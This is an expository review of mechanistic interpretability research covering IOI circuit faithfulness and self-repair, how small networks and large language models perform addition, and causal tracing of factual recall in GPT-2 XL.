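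### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by ablating every head outside it, replacing each ablated activation with its average over the sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, to 87 per cent of the full model's. They use "faithfulness" for how closely a circuit matches the full model's performance. The averages still contain whatever those sentences have in common, including the fact that a name should come next. The 87 per cent therefore measures how much of the model's preference between the two names the circuit reproduces, and the circuit needn't contain whatever makes the model output a name at all.

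A faithful circuit can still omit parts that the model uses. If either of two circuits is enough to perform the task, a researcher who finds only one will get a perfect faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compares how much performance each loses. If the model has two such circuits, removing every head in the known one leaves that circuit empty, but the full model still works.

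The IOI circuit did well when random sets of heads or whole classes were removed, but badly when the set was chosen one head at a time to make the discrepancy as large as possible. The worst sets produced a discrepancy of 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference (the match with the faithfulness score is a coincidence). These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The model evidently has ways of doing the task, or of failing at it, that the circuit doesn't capture.

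Minimality, the last criterion, requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal would expose its contribution. Removing the head as well then changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value in every case. This threshold is low, and the experimenter can choose a favourable set for each head, but the test still excludes heads that do nothing.

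### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads had begun to supply the name. They picked the eight with the largest effect after the ablation and called them backup name mover heads. Before the ablation, four of these already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured "John".

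They suspected that dropout was the cause. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, which rewards the network for working without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. So dropout isn't required for compensation, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

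McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 prompts about facts and compared two measures of a layer's importance. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let the later layers recompute. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of information.

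Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. Late MLP blocks that normally lower the logit of the leading answer also lowered it less. Together, these changes made up for about 70 per cent of the loss at the middle layers, so replacement heads account for only part of that recovery.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single heads and ordinary text, in several families of models. They subtract the head's own lost contribution from the change in the logit. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, then

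$$\text{self-repair} = -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$$

An experimenter using only ablation would underestimate this head's direct contribution by more than half. No single correction factor can remove this bias, because it varies from token to token, and for some tokens the prediction improves after the ablation.

Some of the repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup part. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the division leaves the other contributions slightly larger. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which one head supplies 0.5, and ablating that head makes the remaining contributions 2 per cent larger. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so the measured loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling compensates for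 around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, although they regard the figure as rough.

Individual neurons can also make the loss from ablating a head look smaller. If a head adds *x* to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7*x*, ablating the head removes both contributions and the logit falls by 0.3*x*. Here ablation correctly measures the head's net effect, and the direct effect exaggerates it. For the name movers, ablation understates their contribution, since they supply much of the answer in the intact model but removing them causes a loss of only 5 per cent. They are therefore important for explaining how the model normally produces "Mary", even though removing them does very little to delete the ability.

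Rushing and Nanda saw the backup heads copying names in ordinary text without any ablation, so these heads are more than the spare parts their name suggests. They propose that each layer improves on a draft answer, and that a head does a job if an earlier head has not already done it. As this proposal predicts, the backup heads began to copy names when given the input that the name movers normally receive. The proposal can't be a complete explanation, because induction heads and previous-token heads do not appear to have such replacements.

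### Faithfulness depends on how the ablation is done

The 87 per cent figure also depends on how the circuit is tested. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested the same circuit with small changes to the method. Wang and colleagues had described a circuit of heads and connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating connections instead gave much higher scores. When the test also used the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues think this version of the test best represents the original hypothesis.

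Scores fell when averages were replaced with activations from a single other sentence, and when ablation was applied at every token position. They rose with the number of sentences in the average. Scores were also higher for sentences that named the subject first ("John and Mary") than for those that named the indirect object first.

The same experiment can give different scores depending on how the results are averaged. For example, if the full model's logit differences on two prompts were 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's were 3 and 0.3, averaging the logit differences first would give 1.65 out of 2.05, or 80 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt would give 75 and 300, with an average of 187.5. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores, and that scores for single prompts varied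 enormously, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

Miller and colleagues argue that each of these methods tests the circuit on a different task. They demonstrate this on a tiny transformer that other researchers had built from a known program. The program calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x, which requires each character's position. Setting the connection that carries positions to zero breaks the program, but replacing its activation with one from another input has no effect, because the positions are the same in every input. Whether the connection counts as part of the circuit therefore depends on the method, even though the program is fully known.

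The negative name movers raise a similar problem. They reduce the model's confidence in the correct name, so it is unclear whether a circuit for the task should include them. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, splits faithfulness into two measures for such cases. One rewards parts that improve performance, so omitting the negative heads could raise the score. The other penalises any difference from the full model, better or worse, so on that measure a circuit needs them.

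### Circuits that recur within a task and across tasks

Even a faithful circuit may consist of parts the model needs for everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested this on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were IOI, addition, Boolean logic, questions about colours stated in the prompt, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

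For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked the model's units by estimated importance and kept the top 10 per cent. The units that appeared in at least half of these lists formed the task's circuit. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units, and once with single MLP neurons. They estimated importance with both EAP-IG and RelP, which approximate the effect of patching each unit without running a separate experiment for it. The two methods differ in how they calculate the model's sensitivity to a change.

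Reuse measures consistency as the average share of the units in a prompt's list that belong to the task's circuit. If a prompt's list has 20 units and 17 of them are in the circuit, reuse for that prompt is 85 per cent. The specificity gap is the harm to a task from ablating its own circuit minus the average harm from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks. If accuracy at addition falls by 60 percentage points when the addition circuit is ablated and by an average of 55 when the others are, the gap is 5 points.

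| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Overlap between the two methods' circuits for the same task | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent from prompt to prompt but hardly specific to their tasks, while neuron circuits were specific but had few neurons that recurred across prompts. For most tasks, ablating either kind of circuit did more damage than ablating the same number of random units of the same type, so both would have passed a test of necessity alone. IOI was an exception among the neuron circuits, since ablating its circuit left accuracy on the task unchanged. Li and Subramani also tried directions from a sparse autoencoder in one Gemma model. These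 behaved much like neurons and were not both consistent and specific.

The overlap in the last row is the number of units that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. For heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore changed the circuit more than the choice of task did, which is a serious problem for treating any one circuit as *the* circuit for a behaviour.

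Much of the overlap between tasks comes from MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of these heads sent most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Li and Subramani also ablated only the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. This usually harmed the other task about as much as the first, and addition was the only exception. They suggest that a shared core may be a real feature of how models work, since general-purpose parts could help a model handle new tasks.

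These results do not directly refute the 2022 circuit. Li and Subramani extracted new IOI circuits from larger models, and their method selected MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues had left intact. Setting a dozen MLP blocks to zero might disable a model so thoroughly that it hides any difference between tasks, although the conclusions also held when average activations were used instead of zeros. More direct evidence comes from Merullo and colleagues, who found that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium shared 78 per cent of its heads with the circuit for a task about the colours of objects.

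### Grouped-query attention

A model's design may affect how concentrated its circuits appear. In GPT-2, every attention head computes its own queries, keys and values. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three Qwen2.5 models that use this design with three Pythia models that do not, at sizes from 160 million to 7 billion parameters.

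Venkatesh ablated heads in order of importance until a model had lost 80 per cent of its performance on a task. On IOI, one ablation was enough in every Qwen2.5 model, while the Pythia models needed two to five. The difference was larger for induction on random repeated tokens, where the Qwen2.5 models needed two to six ablations and the two Pythia models that could do the task needed 22 and 28. He concludes that the type of attention is a better predictor of a circuit's concentration than model size.

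The counts are not directly comparable, however. In these Qwen2.5 models, six or seven query heads share each set of keys and values, and ablating one set disables the whole group. Six ablations in Pythia may therefore correspond to one in Qwen2.5. The two families also differ in training data and methods, as Venkatesh acknowledges, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of attention design.

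One bottleneck does not amount to one module either. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the same shared set in the first layer was the most important for both IOI and recalling facts. Ablating it lowered accuracy on facts by 97.2 per cent. Because two such different tasks both need this set, it probably does early processing that later layers generally depend on. Venkatesh found that ablating a random head in a middle layer did not harm IOI, but this control doesn't show that the important part is specific to IOI.

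### A program without a module

The IOI circuit does not pass the test for a module. Ablating the heads that write the answer barely affects the behaviour, because other heads compensate. Wang and colleagues judged the circuit only by performance on IOI, so their results cannot show that other abilities would survive without it. There is reason to doubt that they would, because the induction heads also continue repeated sequences and the backup heads copy names in other text.

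The case for a program is stronger. An algorithm that discards repeated names needs an intermediate value that marks the repeated one, and Wang and colleagues found this value in the position signal. They replaced the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads with activations from sentences in which this signal was different. The resulting fall in the logit difference was at least 88 per cent of the fall from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Replacing the names while keeping their positions produced less than 8 per cent of that fall. This is what one would expect if these heads pass on the repeated name's position, and it is much stronger evidence than a faithfulness score.

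They also used the algorithm to predict a failure. They inserted a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. Both names then occur twice, so discarding repeated names leaves nothing to output. The average logit difference fell to 1.23 on these sentences, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4 per cent of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4 per cent, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors.

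But a model that only discarded repeated names would have to guess between John and Mary, and this one was still right about three times in four. It must also use something else, and Wang and colleagues do not know what. They noticed that the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which their account of the circuit does not cover. The circuit therefore passes the program test in part. One intermediate value behaves as the algorithm requires on ordinary IOI sentences, but the algorithm only partly predicts what happens on unfamiliar ones. Wang and colleagues did not check whether their method would find an equally convincing circuit in an untrained network or for an absurd algorithm.

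## Addition: an algorithm in a small network, many heuristics in language models

Addition is a useful test case because people know several exact procedures for it and can check any answer. Researchers have found a precise algorithm in small networks trained only to add. They disagree about whether large language models also have one or instead use a collection of partial rules.

### Addition as rotation

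The small networks learn modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number *p*, as a clock does with 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113. Training used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the network eventually gave correct answers for nearly all the others.

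From its weights and activations they worked out an algorithm that places numbers on a circle and turns addition into rotation. Choose a whole number *k*, the frequency, and let *w* = 2π*k*/*p*. For inputs *a* and *b*, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Look up the sine and cosine of *wa* and *wb*.
2. Combine them to get the sine and cosine of *w*(*a* + *b*).
3. Give each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).
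4. Add up these scores over a few frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

Steps 2 and 3 use standard trigonometric identities:

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\cos(w(a+b-c))=\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc)+\sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The first two require multiplying values that depend on *a* by values that depend on *b*. The third only multiplies the results by constants, one pair for each *c*, so the network's output weights can do it.

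Take *p* = 5, *a* = 3, *b* = 4 and *k* = 1, so that *w* is a fifth of a turn, or 72 degrees. The inputs sit at 216 and 288 degrees. Step 2 gives a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of 0.59, which is the point at 144 degrees, two fifths of the way round. The scores are:

| Answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(*w*(7 − *c*)) | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The highest score belongs to 2, which is the remainder when 7 is divided by 5.

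One frequency would be enough if the arithmetic were perfect, but when *p* is large, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the closest wrong one. Modulo 113, frequency 14 gives the right answer a score of 1 and a number eight away from it a score of 0.998. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the other four give that wrong number scores of −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42, so its total is 1.4, against 5 for the right answer.

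### Frequencies and neurons

Nanda and colleagues tested the algorithm by deleting frequencies from the network's output scores. Deleting any of the five significantly increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, while deleting any of the other 51 did not. Deleting everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so the network's other computations had made its answers slightly worse.

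The algorithm uses a sine and a cosine for each frequency, and they also found ten matching directions in the activations of the MLP neurons. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss. Removing them raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

The task has so few possible inputs that the researchers could compute the network's scores for all of them. There are therefore no unfamiliar inputs like those that exposed the gaps in the account of indirect object identification. The algorithm is exact, and the network follows it closely, since a weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores.

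However, no single neuron carries a whole frequency. Frequency 14, for example, involves 44 neurons, so ablating one of them would remove only part of it. Most neurons can be grouped by frequency, since for 433 of the 512 a single frequency explains more than 85 per cent of the variance in activation. But the groups don't divide the sums between them, because every frequency contributes to the score of every answer. This network also can't show whether damage to addition spares other abilities, because addition is its only ability.

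In *Assign and Add* (2026), a small transformer learned modular addition with operands that could be numbers or variables standing for numbers. It used the same periodic circuit to add in both cases, so addition was separate from looking up a variable's value. The algorithm also appeared in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), where the numbers were images. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) found that the frequencies a network learns depend partly on the random weights from which training starts.

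For roughly the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the 113 network memorised answers. The rotation circuit formed between then and about pass 9,400, but performance on new pairs stayed poor. It improved suddenly only after weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had begun to remove the memorised answers. This delayed improvement is known as grokking. For thousands of passes, the network therefore had two mechanisms for the same training pairs, and it was impossible to tell from its answers to those pairs which one had produced them. Deleting the five frequencies revealed the shift between mechanisms, because the deletion did more and more damage as the network came to rely on the rotation circuit.

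### The pizza algorithm

A network can place numbers on a circle without adding their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which combined the two inputs with fixed weights. Both learned circles, but only the one with ordinary attention followed Nanda and colleagues' algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock.

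The second network took the point halfway between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies on the line through 3 o'clock and 9 o'clock. So do the midpoints of 1 and 5 and of 7 and 11, and all three pairs add up to 6 on the clock. The line identifies the answer. Since midpoints lie inside the circle, like toppings, the researchers called this algorithm the Pizza. Its scores differ from the Clock's by one factor:

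$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos(w(a+b-c)),\qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

For 3 and 4 modulo 5, the factor is 0.81, so the scores become −0.65, 0.25, 0.81, 0.25 and −0.65, and the answer is still 2. The method fails when the two numbers lie opposite each other on the clock face, because their midpoint is then the centre whatever the answer is. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, though the answers are 8 and 10. The advantage of the Pizza is that it doesn't have to multiply one input by the other. It needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily.

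To tell the algorithms apart, Zhong and colleagues restricted the constant-attention network to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in its scores, and the Clock formula explained 75 per cent. With one circle, the network got only 32.8 per cent of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between *a* and *b*, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent right, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. The network with ordinary attention showed no such dependence on the difference between *a* and *b*.

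They also varied the strength of attention from one design to the other and found sharp transitions between the two algorithms. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and some did not use circles. Correct sums, or even circular representations, are therefore weak evidence that a network uses a particular algorithm.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the two are versions of one algorithm, which they model on the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each remainder picks out an evenly spaced set of numbers, and the two sets have only one member in common in that range.

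A neuron that follows a cosine does something similar. Modulo 66, a neuron with frequency 11 responds equally to all numbers with the same remainder on division by 6. Because 67 is prime, no such exact sets exist modulo 67, so the neuron responds to numbers that nearly fit. Neurons of different frequencies pick out different sets containing the answer, and adding up their outputs finds the number the sets share. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed to separate the right answer from the others by a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of *p*. The number of frequencies learned by Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain MLPs did grow this way. When McCracken and colleagues relabelled the numbers to suit each neuron's frequency, neurons from all three types of network had the same kind of response.

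This is a good argument that the networks share an algorithm at a coarse level of detail, much as both versions of Euclid's method compute the same remainders. But they still differ at a finer level, and knowing only that a network intersects sets isn't enough to predict that a damaged Pizza network will fail on opposite numbers while a damaged Clock network won't.

### A bag of heuristics

Language models learn addition as a by-product of learning to predict text, and they must compute ordinary sums rather than sums modulo a fixed *p*. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied arithmetic in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, using prompts like "226 − 68 =". These models read numbers up to some limit as single tokens, so they can produce the answer in one step.

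Patching showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP blocks in the middle and late layers produce the answer. In Llama 3 8B, a circuit of these parts reproduced 96 per cent of the full model's performance when all activations outside it were replaced by their averages. Probes could read the answer reliably only at the last position and only from layer 16 onwards. In those late MLP blocks, the 200 most important neurons per layer, about 1.5 per cent of each layer's neurons, were enough to produce correct answers.

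Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, so on "226 − 68 =" it activates and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to even operands, remainders or two equal operands. Nikankin and colleagues argue that no neuron computes the answer alone and that many small logit increases combine to produce it.

A made-up example shows how heuristics can combine to give an exact answer. For 46 + 36, suppose one heuristic favours numbers from 80 to 89, another favours even numbers, and a third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 2 on division by 5. Only 82 fits all three. The first heuristic picks out the tens digit, and the other two together pick out the last digit.

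An automatic procedure classified 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator as heuristics. It matched a neuron to a heuristic when the prompts that activated the neuron most strongly overlapped by more than 60 per cent with the prompts the heuristic should cover. Nikankin and colleagues had compiled the list of heuristics by looking at activation patterns, and they acknowledge that human ideas of what counts as a simple pattern may have shaped it.

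The ablations are better evidence than the classification. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the prompts it applied to from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, and lowered accuracy less on other prompts. The researchers also selected neurons for each prompt, using only the operands and the correct result to decide which heuristics should apply. Removing these neurons lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number from heuristics that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of the selected neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even in copies of the model saved early in training.

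The heuristics were less successful at explaining mistakes. In Llama 3 8B, more heuristic neurons applied to the sums the model got wrong than to those it got right, although one might expect errors where few heuristics apply. The neurons' total support for the correct answer was slightly lower on the sums the model got wrong. Predicting an error therefore requires knowing how strongly each heuristic supports an answer, not just how many apply.

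About 45 per cent of the neurons important for each operator mattered for that operator alone. The rest also mattered for at least one other operator, so the neurons don't form a module for addition either.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B. They argue that all three run a form of the Clock. Given all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia 77.2 and Llama 98.0.

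"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" describes a number's activations with nine quantities: one that grows linearly with the number, and a sine and a cosine for each of four circles, which have periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and one circle together trace a helix, so the paper calls the whole shape a generalised helix. For 46 + 36, the circle with period 10 only has to add 6 and 6 to get 2, the last digit of the answer. The circle with period 100 has to reach 82, which it can't distinguish from 182, but the linear quantity can tell them apart.

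To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark reconstructed the first number from the nine quantities alone and patched the reconstruction into a run on a different sum. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the full original activations. Patching with nine directions from a standard compression method, chosen because they capture most of the variation, raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so a helix is not flexible enough to fit any arrangement of the numbers. On some other tasks, including whole-number division by 5, the standard compression method worked better than the helix, so the model's representation of numbers probably has further structure that addition does not need.

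In the mechanism proposed for GPT-J, attention heads (mostly in layers 9 to 14) copy the helices of *a* and *b* to the last position, MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for *a* + *b*, and MLP blocks in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. When all but 1 per cent of the model's neurons were replaced with averages, the model still gave the right answer on 80 per cent of prompts. Replacing the inputs of the retained neurons with fitted periodic functions of *a*, *b* and *a* + *b* preserved about three quarters of their performance.

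The evidence is weakest for the step that defines the Clock algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP blocks use trigonometric identities to combine the helices for *a* and *b*, but they could not isolate that computation. They could show the helices for *a* and *b* going in and the helix for *a* + *b* coming out, but this does not rule out the Pizza algorithm, which would also start and end with circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be one method among several, and the helix for *a* + *b* had less causal effect in Llama than in the other two models.

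Much of the apparent conflict with the bag of heuristics goes away because a neuron with a periodic input and a threshold can act as a heuristic. Suppose a neuron receives cos(2π(*s* − 82)/100), where *s* is the sum, and is active only when this exceeds 0.95. It is active for sums from 77 to 87 and from 177 to 187, so Nikankin and colleagues would class it as a heuristic for a range of results. If the period is 10 instead of 100, the neuron is active for every sum that ends in 2, which makes it a heuristic about remainders.

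The disagreement is about what the model computes before these neurons. If each neuron independently detects a pattern in the operands, there is no central value for the sum. If the model first builds a helix for *a* + *b*, the heuristics in later layers read that value, and changing it should change all of them together.

### Rough size and last digit in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They used circuit tracing, which replaces the model's MLP blocks with a stand-in made of more interpretable features, then follows how those features influence one another on a particular prompt. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at around 92, while the other used a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which promoted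 answers ending in 5. The correct answer, 95, is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

Any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum would have been enough, so this method needs no separate step for carrying the one. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method, including the carry, which did not match the process in the trace. A trace covers only one prompt, and the stand-in only approximates the model, so the result is less general than one from a test over thousands of sums.

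Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) had reported a similar division in other language models. MLP blocks mainly estimated the size of the answer with slowly varying waves, while attention layers used rapidly varying ones to work out properties such as whether the answer was odd or even. Kantamneni and Tegmark found MLP blocks much more important than attention in building the sum. The studies therefore agree more on the kinds of information involved than on which components handle them.

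### Newer evidence from Llama models

If Llama 3.1 8B has a general representation of sums, it should also use that representation in prompts without a plus sign. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports such reuse in questions about cycles. Working out which month comes six months after August, for example, amounts to adding 6 to 8 and subtracting 12. The researchers trained probes only on plain addition to find circles in layer 18, including ones that repeat every 2, 5 and 10. Steering along these circles also changed the model's answers to the cyclic questions. This would be a surprising coincidence if the model used independent heuristics for each kind of question. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes the mechanism as an "addition module" that several tasks share.

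That mechanism looks small. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) follows up a result that located Llama 3.1 8B's addition in 28 neurons of the layer 18 MLP block. It uses transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP block with features that are rarely active. Most of the transcoder features that wrote to the same few output directions each corresponded to one of these neurons. Removing their contributions cut accuracy at addition from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent.

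The set of 28 neurons is compatible with Nikankin and colleagues' set of 3,200. The larger set, spread over 16 layers, was meant to reproduce nearly all of the model's performance, while the 28 are a bottleneck in one layer. The model still got almost a third of sums right without their transcoder counterparts. Calling the 28 a module would also require showing that abilities unrelated to addition survive their removal.

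Individual heuristics seem fairly general too. According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), neurons in three Llama 3 models mostly kept the same heuristic whether a problem was written in symbols, words or code. Agreement was lower for division and when only exactly the same type of heuristic counted as a match.

The evidence for a carry variable is weaker. In the sum 27 + 64 = 91, replacing a carry of one with a carry of zero should give 81. The carry variable that Sutter and colleagues examined passed this kind of swap test, but the model barely needed it for addition. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also reports interventions on a learned carry subspace that supported no simple causal account, but cautions that this does not show that carry information is absent. In the same work, feeding a model's written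 reasoning back in did affect the final answer. A model can thus use intermediate values it has written down even if nobody can find them in its activations.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that the carry is a continuous quantity that the model rounds, with some noise. As a rough example, the last digits of 46 and 34 add up to exactly ten, so a small downward error would lose the carry and give 70 instead of 80. This fits earlier work in which mistakes in sums of around ten digits tended to leave a digit off by one, as reviewed in *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors.

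How a model divides numbers into tokens may determine whether it needs to carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma 2 9B tokenizes each digit separately, so it must have some extra procedure for combining digits. In Mistral-7B, which also uses single-digit tokens, researchers found middle-layer attention heads that control carries of different lengths, and intervening on the model raised its accuracy on 20-digit sums from 2 to 38 per cent. These findings are compatible with a helix for numbers below 100 in Llama, but they mean there is probably no single way that language models add.

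### Whether heuristics are a program

A set of heuristics can satisfy the causal test for a program. We can represent each heuristic as a true-or-false variable and take the number with the most votes as the answer. Each variable then has a meaning, and switching it changes the votes in a definite way. The heuristics work in parallel, but so do the first two comparisons in the two-pair algorithm, so this does not rule them out.

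Such a program and schoolbook addition both get every ordinary sum right, but they could give different answers if an experimenter changed an intermediate result. Suppose a model adds 46 and 36 by combining an accurate estimate of the size with a separate last digit, and an experimenter replaces that digit with the 8 from 19 + 29. The model should answer 78, the number nearest to 82 that ends in 8. If it used schoolbook addition, it should answer 88, because 9 + 9 also carries a one and the tens digit stays 8.

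A bag of heuristics may fit too easily. If it had a separate rule for each of the 10,000 sums, it would be a lookup table and would predict nothing about a new sum. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a causal model with no intermediate variables is trivially faithful, because it doesn't describe the inside of the network. The paper's method allows different causal models for different inputs and counts how many inputs get a model with intermediate variables at a given level of accuracy. On arithmetic in GPT-2 small, combinations of causal models explained more inputs than single models did. By the same standard, a short list of heuristics that covers many sums is a better explanation than a list that adds a new rule for every exception.

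Nikankin and colleagues' results partly meet this standard. They predicted which prompts an ablation would harm, sometimes using only the operands and the result, and the predictions were right on average. But an ablation only shows that an answer gets worse. They did not swap one heuristic's value for another and predict the new answer, and the number of applicable heuristics did not predict the errors the model made without ablation.

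Kantamneni and Tegmark came closer, because patching in the helix for *a* + *b* moved the model towards one particular sum. Together with the evidence that other tasks in Llama use the same circles, this makes a coarse program the most plausible account for small numbers. On this account, the model represents the operands, forms a periodic representation of their sum, and reads it out through many neurons that each narrow down the answer. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, think this parallel use of dissimilar mechanisms distinguishes language models from human thinkers. The mechanisms could still form a program together, but nobody has yet tested an algorithm for the step from two helices to one.

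## Factual recall: where facts are read and where they can be changed

To complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", a model must hold the fact in its weights in some form, because nothing in the prompt implies it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, retrieves such facts, and then tried to rewrite them there. Both attempts seemed to succeed, but later work showed that the success in locating facts does not explain the success in rewriting them.

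### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is activation patching with random noise in place of a second prompt. It has three runs:

1. In the *clean run*, the experimenter saves every activation.
2. In the *corrupted run*, the experimenter adds random noise to the encodings of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about.
3. In the *restored run*, the noise stays, but the experimenter puts back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. The later layers then compute as usual.

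*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a trace of this prompt in which the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows which activations raise that probability again. Experimenters often restore several adjacent layers together because the effect of restoring a single layer can be small.

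Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at a single point, the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Activations at the end of the prompt also had a large effect in the last layers, as expected, because the model is about to give its answer there. The effect at the subject was a new finding. MLP blocks accounted for more of it than attention did, with a peak of 6.6 points compared with 1.6 for attention.

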